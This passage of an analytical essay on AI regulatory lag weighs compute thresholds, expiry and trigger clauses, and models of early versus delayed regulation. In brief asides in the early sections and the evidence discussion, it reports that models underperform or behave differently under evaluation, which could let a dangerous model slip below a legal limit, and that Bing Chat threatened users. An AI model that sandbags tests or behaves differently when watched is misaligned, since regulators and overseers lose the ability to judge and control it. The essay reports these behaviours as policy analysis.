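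Such a rule depends on the quality of its tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. In one experiment, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests. In other experiments, models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which could let a dangerous model score below a legal limit.

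Regulators are still working out how to test models. In its guidelines, the European Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. Its AI Office has also asked experts for help with evaluations through a *Call for participants* for a workshop.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes a sensible compromise: use training compute as a first filter to decide which models need closer scrutiny, then use capabilities and estimated risk to decide on safeguards. But if the compute threshold is out of date, regulators may never examine a dangerous model that falls below it. The power to designate individual models helps only if someone notices the dangerous ones.

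#### Review and expiry clauses

A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule by a set date, while an expiry clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. *Position*, the conference paper on stalled US AI bills, recommends planned adaptation, in which a law provides for its own revision from the start.

Regular reviews are not enough if other parts of the law stay fixed, as with the American ozone standard and its clean-up deadlines. Reviews also take time to have any effect. If a review reveals a serious fault in an EU law and fixing it requires another law, the ordinary 17-month process starts again.

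Expiry clauses put more pressure on legislators, but they do not guarantee that legislators will seriously reconsider a law. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, extended them briefly, and made 14 permanent in March 2006. A useful safety rule can also lapse because legislators are busy or divided. For rules against catastrophic risks, a mandatory review with a deadline for replacing outdated parts is probably safer than automatic expiry.

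#### Laws passed in advance with a trigger

*Position* also recommends passing laws before they are needed. A legislature would agree on the duties now, but they would take effect only when AI met a stated condition. Most of the lag would then pass before the danger arrived. The AI Act's compute threshold works this way for individual models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold, and the extra duties follow without another vote.

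AI companies have made similar "if-then" commitments voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models had crossed their danger thresholds, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is encouraging evidence that people can act on a trigger before they have proof. But outside checks on these commitments are limited, and the companies wrote the conditions themselves.

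Leicht thinks conditional laws are better in theory than in practice. If the condition is a judgement by an expert panel, companies cannot easily predict when the law will apply. If the condition is a test score, a developer may train a model to score differently or make it underperform. He also sees a political problem, because legislators get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

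His objection to vague conditions is weaker when the potential harm is very large, since some uncertainty for companies may then be acceptable. His objection to test scores is a good reason not to rely on any single score. A law could apply when a model meets any of several conditions, such as high training compute, a worrying test result or designation by a regulator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes a law that defines large frontier developers by revenue, as California's SB 53 does. A revenue threshold doesn't become obsolete when training methods change, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

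Deciding which models a law should cover can also delay it. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* expected a British bill on frontier AI within weeks, but noted that the bill might need a new way to decide which models to cover. In September 2026, Ansari still listed the UK approach as non-statutory.

### Should lawmakers write rules for AI at all?

Dickinson objects to any attempt to design special rules that keep up with technology. He argues that legislators have to guess where a technology is going, so they write rules before it is clear what questions the technology will raise. Large companies can then shape the rules to suit themselves, while smaller rivals have to fit their products to an old design. Over time, researchers and investors may move into less regulated fields just because the law there is easier to comply with. An outdated rule could therefore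 distort a whole field even if it no longer prevented any harm.

He also worries about legal ossification, because agencies that find rulemaking too burdensome may turn to guidance and informal enforcement, which are faster but give the public less chance to object. The evidence that procedure causes ossification was already mixed, and the EU's compute threshold is another case that fits that explanation poorly, because the Commission has a fairly simple procedure for changing the threshold and still hasn't changed it.

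Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, argues in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) that technology is usually the wrong target for regulation. Rules are normally meant to prevent some harmful conduct or effect, which people may be able to bring about with several technologies. A rule that names one technology can fail to cover the same conduct carried out with another, and can restrict harmless uses of the one it names.

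The EU's ban on nudification apps supports her argument fairly well. It applies only to AI, but it covers the harmful use no matter how a developer trains the system, so it should last much longer than a ban on a particular kind of image generator.

Targeting conduct is harder when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. A law against releasing a deadly virus does not establish whether an AI company must test a model for the ability to help design one. A technical threshold can be useful for deciding which companies must test, even though it will go out of date. Bennett Moses's argument is strongest as advice about the duties themselves, which lawmakers can define by the harm to be prevented. They can then put the threshold for who has those duties in a part of the law that is easier to change.

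#### Vague rules move the delay

General rules do not eliminate lag. If the legislature does not say how a rule applies to a new technology, regulators and courts have to decide later.

This has happened with the AI Act. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission's guidelines on them are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, which gave developers a clearer idea of what it expected. That was almost 13 months after the duties began, long enough for three and a half doublings at METR's latest rate.

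A delay after a duty begins is still better than the same delay before it, because companies already have to do something to comply and the regulator can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. A careful company may do more than the law turns out to require, although a careless one can exploit the uncertainty to do less.

Courts are less suited to deciding what counts as reasonable care when the harm could be catastrophic. Under the general law that Dickinson favours, judges usually decide this after someone has been harmed and sued. That can work for a defective product or a defamatory chatbot, where compensation is possible and later companies learn from the ruling, but the first case over an irreversible catastrophe would come too late.

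## Is it better to regulate early or to wait for evidence?

One way to wait is to leave AI to general law until someone suffers harm. Lawmakers who wait will know more when they write the rules, but people may be harmed before then. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much they would learn and how much danger would build up in the meantime.

### The option to regulate later

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues for waiting by using an idea from finance called a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A company considering a new factory can build it now or wait to see whether demand holds up. Because a factory is hard to undo, the option to wait has value, and the company should build now only if the expected profit is large enough to make up for losing that option.

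Rinehart argues that regulators hold the same kind of option. They can act now or wait until they know more, so a new rule should be good enough to justify giving up that flexibility. He concludes that when technology moves further ahead of the law, the best response is often to wait.

He mainly worries about hurried state laws, which could leave the United States worse off. A mistaken rule can also be hard to remove once companies have spent money complying with it. Even a number in a rule can be hard to change, as the EU's compute threshold shows.

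Rinehart denies that waiting leaves AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection and product recall powers. Critics say the risks are too high to wait, but he replies that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government and that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks.

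That reply is weak if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself. It is stronger if detection means finding early warnings. But AI companies hold most of the relevant information, so the government may need new rules just to get access to it.

The comparison with finance also has limits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites earlier work in which a staged decision counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a genuine choice still to make. A government that postpones a rule against a catastrophe has no limit on its losses, unlike a company that postpones a factory and risks some lost profit. The government's power to act later may also shrink as the industry grows.

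### What can go wrong during the wait

Eguiluz and colleagues use the drug thalidomide to argue for early regulation. It caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies before the US Congress required rigorous clinical trials for new drugs, a change that could protect only later patients.

They also point to aviation. In 1959, about one flight in 25,000 in the United States and Canada ended in a fatal crash. In recent years, the figure for the United States and the EU has been about one in 29 million. They credit much of this improvement to regulation, though aircraft also improved for other reasons. The example supports learning from experience as much as acting early, because investigators could study each crash and change the rules before the next one. Society couldn't learn this way from a catastrophe it can't recover from.

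Waiting for evidence also delays regulation longer than it seems, because the regulatory lag starts only when lawmakers decide to act. If they study a risk for 31 months and then need 17 months to pass a law, the whole process takes 48 months.

### When acting now beats waiting

A short formula can combine both arguments. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, K the cost of the rule, and B(L) the harm the rule averts if the danger is real and the rule arrives after a lag of L months. Suppose waiting w months would settle whether the danger is real, and lawmakers would then regulate only if it was.

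| Choice | Result if the danger is real | Result if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | B(L) − K | −K |
| Wait w months | B(L + w) − K | 0 |

Weighting each result by its probability, acting now is worth pB(L) − K on average, and waiting is worth p[B(L + w) − K]. Acting now is therefore better when

p[B(L) − B(L + w)] > (1 − p)K

The left side is the protection that waiting is expected to lose, and the right side is the money it is expected to save by avoiding an unnecessary rule. The cost of the rule when the danger is real cancels out, because lawmakers would adopt the rule either way. The formula holds only if the later rule is worth its cost when the danger is real. If it isn't, waiting means never regulating, and acting now is better whenever pB(L) is greater than K.

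Suppose the hazard grows as in the steady-progress calculations, starting at 0.1% a month and doubling every 7 months, and a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm. If the danger is real, a fully effective rule prevents about 93.5 units of expected harm over five years if it arrives in month 17, but only about 29.2 if it arrives in month 48. Waiting the extra 31 months therefore adds 64.3 units of expected harm. With a 10% chance that the danger is real, acting now is better if 6.43 is greater than 0.9K, which means K must be below about 7.

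A cost of 7 is 7% of the damage the catastrophe would do. If that damage were $10 trillion, acting now would be better than waiting as long as the rule cost less than about $700 billion, even though the danger is probably not real.

The table gives the highest cost at which acting now wins, with a 17-month lag throughout.

| Wait | p = 1%, T = 7 | p = 10%, T = 7 | p = 30%, T = 7 | p = 10%, T = 3.6 |
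|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 12 months | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| 24 months | 0.4 | 4.4 | 17 | 8.8 |
| 31 months | 0.6 | 7.1 | 28 | 8.8 |

Short waits are much easier to defend than long ones. If six months of research would settle the question, waiting for it would be worthwhile unless the rule imposed little burden. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, however, a one-year wait loses almost as much as a 31-month wait does with a doubling time of 7 months. The last column stops rising at 8.8 because a rule that arrives after month 40 would prevent almost nothing, so waiting longer loses little more.

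#### Waiting may teach little

The table assumes that waiting always produces an answer, which favors waiting. If six months of research had only a one-in-four chance of settling the question, and lawmakers would regulate anyway if it didn't, waiting would avoid an unnecessary rule only a quarter as often. The highest cost of a rule at which acting now is the better choice would then rise from about 0.5 to 1.8. If a 31-month wait had no chance of producing an answer, that limit would rise from 7.1 to about 9.4, the point at which the rule costs as much as the harm it is expected to prevent.

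When a hazard is growing, the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety. In the 7-month example, a real danger would have only a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first 31 months. Someone who initially thinks there is a 10% chance the danger is real should therefore still put it at about 8.3% after 31 months without a catastrophe.

Research and testing could produce more evidence, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Lawmakers who wait should therefore be able to say what evidence they expect and roughly when.

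Climate economists face a similar choice. An example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when learning is slow and the climate could tip quickly. AI has doubling times of a few months, so it looks closer to the second case unless safety research is unusually fast.

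#### Cheap repeal favours acting now

If lawmakers can recover half the cost of an unnecessary rule by repealing it, a false alarm costs half as much, and the limit in the main example doubles from about 7 to 14. Repeal recovers much less if companies have to spend most of the money before the rule takes effect.

A government can also learn during the lag. If it starts drafting now and good evidence shows within 17 months that the danger isn't real, it can drop the bill before companies have to comply. This follows Rinehart's own reasoning, since a bill in progress is also an option, and keeping it open takes fairly few resources.

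But dropping a bill may be politically difficult, and the EU needed eight months just to postpone part of its AI Act. This argument for starting early therefore works best if the law includes an easy way to suspend the duties it imposes.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption

The formula treats regulation as a single decision, but governments can also control how quickly a technology spreads. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

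The conclusion depends mainly on three assumptions. The first is that damage grows in proportion to the new technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. The second is that a disaster, if one is going to happen, arrives at a constant average rate. The third is that society learns about the risk as time passes, however many sectors use the technology, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

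A planner who weighs all the costs and benefits should let a sector switch when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, α is how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it would do there. The discount rate ρ is how quickly future output loses value compared with output today.

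The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the currently estimated probability of a disaster, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The term in brackets is the long-run loss from being stuck with a harmful technology.

Gradual adoption is best because sectors where the technology could do less harm can benefit early while the others wait. In a numerical example, the chance of an eventual disaster starts at 20%, and the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Adoption should speed up as society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

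#### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when a new technology could do a lot of damage, society should adopt it more slowly the better it is. In their example, full adoption should take about 40 years if output from the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

Faster growth strengthens the case for delay in two ways. It makes a future disaster more harmful, because the damage grows with the technology. It also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay gives up only a small part of the total benefit.

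If damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption, because the technology is worth using in the long run even after a disaster. But when the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large makes it best to wait longer, even if the expected damage is small.

The long delays don't provide a timetable for AI, because the result depends heavily on how close growth comes to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 4%, raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks the gap ρ − gₙ from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes the long-run damage term seven times as large for the same quality of technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the important parameters are very uncertain and that their conclusions depend on the assumptions.

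Their more practical finding is that companies adopt too quickly if they don't bear all of the damage. A tax can correct this, but a single tax rate for every sector may not delay adoption in the right sectors. They therefore suggest that regulators could let low-risk sectors adopt the new technology freely and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until later. This requires less information than setting a separate tax for each sector, though regulators would still need to know roughly where the worst damage would occur.

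### Learning by using AI

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different conclusion by changing the assumption about how society learns of harms. He calls the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because it happens whether or not anyone uses the technology. In his main model, society discovers harms only through real use, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

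Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. With a 30% chance that it is harmful, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. But adoption also reveals whether AI is harmful, so society can keep using it in the second period only if it is safe. The 70% chance of keeping that benefit is worth 0.63 after a 10% discount, which outweighs the expected loss in the first period and makes adopting AI worthwhile.

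This depends on society being able to stop using AI after the first period. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious. A pessimistic planner may still want a little adoption as an experiment if the chance of harm isn't too high.

Gans focuses on harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is persuasive for many of them. A school can try an AI tutor for a year and drop it if pupils learn less, and no laboratory test could have measured the effect as well. The argument doesn't apply to a catastrophe that people can discover only when it happens, because by then it is too late to act on what they learned.

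#### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. Scaling up is irreversible, and the company may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success. It may also know more than the regulator.

One paper proves that the best policy for the worst case is a cap on how far the technology can scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap stops the company from going faster than the regulator thinks wise but leaves it free to go slower. A company that chooses to go slower probably has a reason to be careful, and society benefits from that caution too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know exactly how the company learns or what it wants.

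The proof does not establish how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that society may still be some distance from needing any policy action. To them, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 now seems premature. They argue that more powerful models have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal.

Those lessons can fairly count as a benefit of continuing. But the lack of a catastrophe since 2023 is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking, for the same reason that 31 uneventful months barely lowered the 10% estimate.

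A legislature would also have to delegate the adjustments to an agency, because ordinary lawmaking is too slow for them.

### How much evidence should policy demand?

Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before governments impose costly rules. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants lawmakers to understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems before they depart from existing regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them.

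If they are right, nobody can reliably estimate p, the chance that the danger is real. But lawmakers can use the act-or-wait formula to calculate how high p would have to be to justify acting now. In the main example, a rule that costs 1 is worth starting now if p exceeds about 1.5%. Lawmakers may find it easier to judge whether p is above that level than to estimate it exactly, though they would still need estimates of the harm and how quickly it grows.

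Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence can make evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have worked for or received money from companies that regulation would affect.

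Some supporters of early regulation compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. The comparison is a useful warning that people may ask for evidence in order to stall, but by the 1960s there was already substantial evidence that smoking caused cancer. There is much less evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, so people can doubt it in good faith.

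#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between two types of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help the government learn.

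The act-or-wait formula supports reporting duties. A reporting duty usually costs much less than a ban, so K is low, and it helps regulators learn more during any later wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar point about firms, which can spend a limited amount on a trial before deciding whether to adopt AI fully. A firm that only waits can still decide either way later, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business.

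Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and records of computing power. They found that, as of February 2025, the EU fully met nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States each met only one, by having a government AI institute.

They call the extra paperwork from registration practically negligible compared with AI's risks. That seems right for registration, but less so for all 15 goals together, because independent assessments of advanced models require skilled staff and access to secret systems. The government also needs staff to read the reports if they are to achieve much.

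Supporters of early regulation and those who would wait for evidence disagree less than their slogans suggest. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. A reporting duty is hardly highly committal, so it could be adopted on less evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised the article's proposals as vague and noted that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to industry. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to speed up that work.

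The harder disagreement is over costly limits on the most capable models. Reporting requirements don't settle it, because lawmakers still have to decide how worrying a report must be before they act.

### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* shows how a small group of specialists saw the pacing problem in mid-2024. It used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. The researchers invited 203 experts on European AI policy, and 29 took part in at least one round, with 22 in the first and 19 in the second.

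In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and the rest were neutral. 86% said this would be undesirable or very undesirable.

One participant, Respondent 7, rejected the idea that regulation always lags, calling it an old argument that is "not universally true". Respondent 7 argued that regulation sets out a society's values and expectations, which new technologies have to fit. The respondent cited the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as laws that don't depend on a particular technology.

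The GDPR partly supports this. It already applied when ChatGPT appeared, so the EU didn't need a new law to protect personal data from chatbots. But other participants thought that large language models were hardly compatible with the GDPR and criticised weak enforcement, so even a law that is in place from the start can be slow to have an effect. Some also worried that if regulators wait until a technology is in wide use, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change.

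The study is better evidence of what European policy specialists believed than of whether they were right. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second, which the study acknowledges may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. Even so, only about half the panel thought it desirable to restrict larger and more capable models severely for safety reasons, and fewer than one in ten thought such restrictions likely within the next few years.

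When asked what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changed, 84% of respondents rated having enough resources for enforcement as somewhat or very important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology. A government that regulates early but doesn't hire people to enforce the rules could lose much of the time it gained.
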